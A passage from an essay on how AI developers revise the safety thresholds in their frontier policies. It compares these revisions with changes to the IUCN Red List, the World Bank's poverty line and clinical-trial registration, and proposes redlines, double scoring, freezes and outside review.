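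Researchers can also correct the earlier categories. In *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (2023), Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues used current knowledge to estimate which category each species would have had in 1980 and 2004. On that consistent basis, the share of amphibian species under threat rose from 37.9% in 1980 to 39.4% in 2004 and 40.7% in the latest assessment.

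AI developers could use similar codes to record whether a verdict changed because the model improved, the test changed, the line moved or staff learned more. But codes for changed verdicts would miss the example of the line at 70, because the company reported the same verdict twice. To cover such cases, developers would also have to explain unchanged verdicts whenever the rule behind them had changed.

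The World Bank has gone further by publishing results under old and new rules. In June 2025 it raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 a day at 2017 prices to $3.00 at 2021 prices. *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) shows that the new line and new data together raised the Bank's estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. The Bank recalculated its figures back to 1990, so the new line did not produce a false jump in poverty in 2025. It also kept a series based on the old prices. Its technical notes, *PIP data update on June 5, 2025* (2025), list and explain the changes to the data.

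The difference between the old and new poverty totals is still easy to misinterpret, because the World Bank changed its data and its poverty line at the same time. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the two effects by applying the old line, adjusted for inflation, to the new data.

| Data and line | People in extreme poverty in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Old data, old line ($2.15) | about 690 million |
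| New data, old line adjusted for inflation ($2.38) | about 540 million |
| New data, new line ($3.00) | 817 million |

The new data lowered the total by about 150 million and the higher line raised it by about 280 million, which produced the published net increase of 125 million. A developer that changes a test and a threshold together could similarly hide a loosened threshold in the net result, so it should also publish the new test's result under the old threshold, converting the scores if the scales differ.

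The Bank had little freedom to choose a convenient poverty line. It takes the median national poverty line among low-income countries, which was $3.04 across 23 countries, and rounds it to the nearest ten cents. It also kept its goal of reducing extreme poverty below 3% by 2030, although the higher line made that goal harder to meet. Both facts suggest good faith, though an organisation that fights poverty may also benefit from showing that the problem is large.

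### Constructs, redlines and reinterpretations

Our World in Data nevertheless wrote that the change had "shifted the goalposts" for the UN's goal of ending extreme poverty. That is true if extreme poverty means being unable to afford a fixed basket of goods, because the line rose by about 26% after inflation. But the World Bank has long said that it means being poor by the standards of the poorest countries. Under that definition, the standard stayed the same and the Bank measured it again. The Bank attributes much of the increase to better surveys, mostly in West Africa, which recorded household spending that earlier surveys had missed.

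Because the Bank stated its construct separately from the number, readers can see exactly what they disagree about. An AI developer could do the same with little effort by specifying, for example, that a threshold concerns sabotage by models rather than the pace of research, and then describing the test as its current way of measuring that danger. The easiest way to evade this constraint is to choose a construct so vague that almost any test would fit, such as "catastrophic risk". The developer can make this harder by writing down in advance what would show that the test had failed as a measure, such as a plainly weak system passing it.

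Numbered versions and redlines also take little effort, but a redline of a complete rewrite is of little use. After a complete rewrite, the developer could instead list every old commitment beside its replacement, or beside the word "removed", and give a reason for each change. Anthropic would then have had to mention radiological and nuclear weapons in February 2026. A developer could still meet this requirement with reasons too general to dispute. A better standard would require the developer to name a case that the old rule got wrong, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it described AI that merely offsets a slowdown.

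Reinterpretations are the hardest changes to record. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that IUCN has not changed its criteria since 2001 but has updated its guidance on applying them 16 times. Some updates can change a species' category. Until 2022, for instance, assessors could list a species as Near Threatened because it depended on conservation work, but the guidance no longer allows this. IUCN's reason codes include a catch-all for changes in the guidance and in an assessor's attitude to risk, which covers a species that changes category only because a more cautious biologist assessed it.

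A developer could similarly log the date its staff began to demand stronger proof or give more weight to forecasts. Such a log would have shown whether Anthropic's staff did either in November 2026.

The log won't help if staff don't notice that their interpretation has changed. Akçakaya and colleagues describe a study in which assessors reached very different results from the same evidence because they interpreted it differently. To check for changes in interpretation, a developer could write descriptions of 20 imaginary borderline models and ask staff to judge them every six months. If the verdicts changed while the policy and the descriptions stayed the same, the interpretation must have changed. The exercise would take some staff time, and the developer would have to keep people from repeating answers they remember.

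### Clinical trials before and after registration

Medical researchers can move the goalposts by changing which result of a trial they treat as the main one. If they test a useless drug on 14 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

Trial registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publicly declare in advance the outcomes they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for its effect in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

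| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Kaplan and Irvin argue that these 12 might have reported a positive result if nobody had declared a main outcome beforehand.

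This evidence is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Every registered trial was also a later trial, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment helps, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Their tables also show that 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Registration could have locked in those trials' outcome measures before publication, but probably not before the trials began.

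Other comparisons disagree. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%), compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. One explanation it offers is that researchers registered promising trials early. Researchers who register may differ in many ways from those who don't, so none of these studies isolates the effect of registration.

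In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether researchers kept to the outcomes they had declared. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each article with the trial's protocol or, if they couldn't find one from before the trial, with its registry entry. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that tell researchers to declare and explain any change of outcome.

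Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

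One journal responded that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. But each comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours, and few readers will spend that long on a single article. When a developer publishes two versions of a policy without a redline, its readers also have to make the comparison themselves.

A public record makes switching detectable, but someone still has to check it and be able to publish what they find. This should be easier for AI policies than for clinical trials, because only about a dozen developers have such policies and journalists and researchers already follow them closely. But much of the evidence behind a verdict on an AI system is confidential, whereas a trial's published results show which outcomes the researchers reported.

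### When a change takes effect, and who approves it

A freeze applies the idea of registration to thresholds by preventing a developer from changing the rule for a model it is already testing. The developer should still be able to publish a change at any time, but the change should apply only to models whose testing starts later. A complete ban on edits during testing would be impractical, because a developer that tested six models a year for two months each could never edit its policy.

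Under a freeze, the developer might have to judge one more model by a test it knows to be flawed, but it could publish the new test's result alongside. Anthropic's rule about its overall pace of research isn't tied to any one model, so a freeze on its wording would have to last until the next scheduled assessment. Anthropic's August 2026 report would then have used the April wording, with the result under the July wording alongside.

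Staff can often predict a model's score from a partly trained version, so a developer could still change the rule just before formal testing. Freezing the rule when training begins would help. Revisions could also follow a timetable that someone outside the developer controls. For example, the World Bank revises its poverty line when an international programme releases new price data. The next release is due in 2027. The Bank still has some discretion, since it adopted the latest prices about a year after their release.

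Stricter approval for loosening has a parallel in the IUCN Red List. IUCN moves a species to a higher-risk category without delay, but to a lower-risk one only after the species has not met the higher category's criteria for at least five years. The delay is meant to rule out temporary recoveries. Lin and colleagues give the example of the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that came off the threatened lists in 1996 after its population recovered. The population then fell by about 75% between 2001 and 2006, so even a five-year wait might not have been long enough.

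IUCN is also cautious about changing the criteria themselves. Akçakaya and colleagues list six conditions for a major change. For example, a new measure must have both a causal and a statistical link to extinction, and each category's level of risk must stay roughly constant. Researchers can test a proposal on simulated species or past extinctions, whose outcomes are known. AI developers could similarly test a proposed threshold on older models whose abilities are now well understood.

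A developer can apply a stricter rule to loosening only if it can establish which edits loosen the policy. This is difficult when the developer combines several changes, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or calls a change a clarification. One solution is to apply the old and new wording to a set of past and hypothetical models, and to treat the edit as a loosening if any model would face lighter requirements under the new wording. Anthropic's July 2026 edit would count as a loosening, because two of the four hypothetical cases discussed earlier met the April test but not the July one. The edit would then have needed stronger approval, perhaps from an outside body as well as the board. A developer making an honest repair for a good reason should still be able to get that approval.

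The drawback is that rules that are too strict become harder to correct. Suppose staff propose ten tightenings and ten loosenings, all sensible and of the same size, and the approval process lets through nine of the tightenings but only five of the loosenings. The policy ends up four steps stricter than it should be, and the company will be more tempted to abandon it.

### What an outside judge needs to see

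METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a developer can let outsiders examine confidential evidence. Such reviews take time on both sides, risk leaks, and need qualified reviewers, who are scarce. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that broader review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations could do it. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

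A developer can weaken a review by choosing a friendly judge, withholding evidence or asking too narrow a question. The last is easy to overlook. A reviewer asked only to check the successor's score of 75 against the line of 80 would correctly report that the model had not crossed it. The reviewer therefore needs to see the old rule and the reasons for changing it, and needs the right to publish a conclusion about them. COMPare's unpublished letters show why the right to publish matters.

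Anthropic already commissions a third party each year to check whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. That reviewer could also compare the policy's change log with its text, a small task that needs no confidential information. In October 2024, a reviewer doing this would have found that the log omitted the new exception for reckless competitors.

Most published proposals for AI safety frameworks deal with only part of this problem. The EU's Code of Practice requires a detailed log of changes but doesn't require developers to publish it. GovAI suggests board approval, but more for releasing capable models than for amending the policy. The critic of Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite would leave most of the burden to outside auditors. In an audit of AGI definitions, Aguilera Briones asks who may revise them, and the question applies equally to safety thresholds. A fuller proposal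 would combine the Code's log with public double scoring and give the outside judge authority to examine revisions as well as verdicts.

### Keeping the verdict apart from the consequence

When a developer changes a definition and its consequence together, outsiders can't easily tell which change it wanted. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed both the entry-level research test and the promise to pause. If Anthropic had first voted on the promise alone, outsiders could have seen whether it still had trouble with the old test once the consequence was milder.

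The giant panda's case shows that a species' status can be revised without weakening its safeguards. IUCN moved the panda from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2016 after its numbers recovered, but China kept it in the country's highest class of legal protection.

IUCN advises against basing a species' national protection status directly on its Red List category, but some policies in China and South Korea do this. Lin and colleagues describe the resulting pressure over the black-faced spoonbill, a wading bird that assessors have proposed moving from Endangered to Least Concern. Critics of the proposal point out that the bird's threatened status helped to create protected areas and stop military activity at breeding sites. These are good reasons to keep protecting the bird, but they have little bearing on how likely it is to go extinct. Staff at an AI company face similar pressure when a finding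 that a model is dangerous would automatically delay its release.

Separate amendments take longer, and for a while the safeguards may not suit the new definition. A developer could also keep a strict threshold but remove all the duties that apply when a model crosses it. That would be easy to see, though, because the developer would have to delete the duties openly instead of arguing that no model had triggered them.

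### Old names for new things

IUCN has often avoided stretching a category to cover a new purpose. Some conservationists wanted the Red List to reflect how far a species had fallen from its historical numbers, or how much it depended on continuing protection. IUCN created a separate measure for these, the Green Status of Species, and kept the Red List for extinction risk. A species can now be "Least Concern" on the Red List and "depleted" on the Green Status without contradiction.

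The World Bank kept the name "extreme poverty" when it raised the line, which is reasonable given what the term measures. But readers who compare an old headline with a new one may think the world has become poorer. For example, the World Bank (2025) puts the number of extremely poor people in sub-Saharan Africa in 2022 at 559 million, up from 448 million in its earlier estimate for the same year. A label with a date or version identifier, such as "$3.00 poverty", would reduce the confusion.

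A new label also has drawbacks. The public has to learn it, and laws or contracts that use the old one may need amending. A developer could also retire a label just when a model is about to meet its criteria. Developers should therefore retire the name of a safety threshold only after stating what will now trigger each duty attached to it.

### When strict rules lead to abandonment

Features that make rules harder to change can also do harm. A company writes its first thresholds when it knows least about the dangers, so some will be wrong. If it can't correct them easily, it has to keep applying bad tests, and the mistakes build up until dropping the whole policy looks easier than repairing it. Anthropic's experience partly fits this pattern. According to GovAI, Anthropic had come to regard specifying safeguards for distant capability levels as "overly rigid", and it replaced the policy in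 a single rewrite. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar objection to COMPare, writing that declaring outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship", though they agreed it was important.

Goldacre and colleagues answered the objection well by pointing out that the CONSORT guidelines let researchers change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change. The COMPare team did this when it added two outcomes that were not in its original plan. Most of the nine features work the same way. A developer that publishes redlines, scores models twice, logs reinterpretations and separates consequences from definitions can still correct a mistake the day it finds one. The objection is much stronger against a freeze and against stricter approval for loosening, because both are meant to slow the developer down.

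IUCN's history suggests how to limit that drawback. It adopted its numerical criteria in 1994, and two years later people complained that they might not work for commercially fished species. IUCN reviewed the criteria and published a revised version in 2001. The criteria have been stable since that early correction, and frequent updates to the guidance have dealt with many smaller problems. A developer could likewise make its definitions and thresholds hard to change but let staff update test instructions quickly, with a log and double scoring to catch any update that alters a verdict.

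The comparison with IUCN is limited because AI developers sell the systems they assess, and because AI usually changes faster than extinction risk. ChatGPT did not exist five years before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a five-year wait would be too long for an AI threshold. A deadline for review would work better. For example, a developer could promise to review each threshold every 12 months and keep the old one in force until it approved a replacement. The developer would then have a regular opportunity to fix mistakes, and less reason to make changes just before a release.

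A company can still abandon a voluntary policy altogether, but outsiders can keep applying the old thresholds if the company publishes its models' scores and describes the tests in enough detail. In the example, anyone could check the successor against the old threshold using its score of 75, but not if the company had published only "not crossed".
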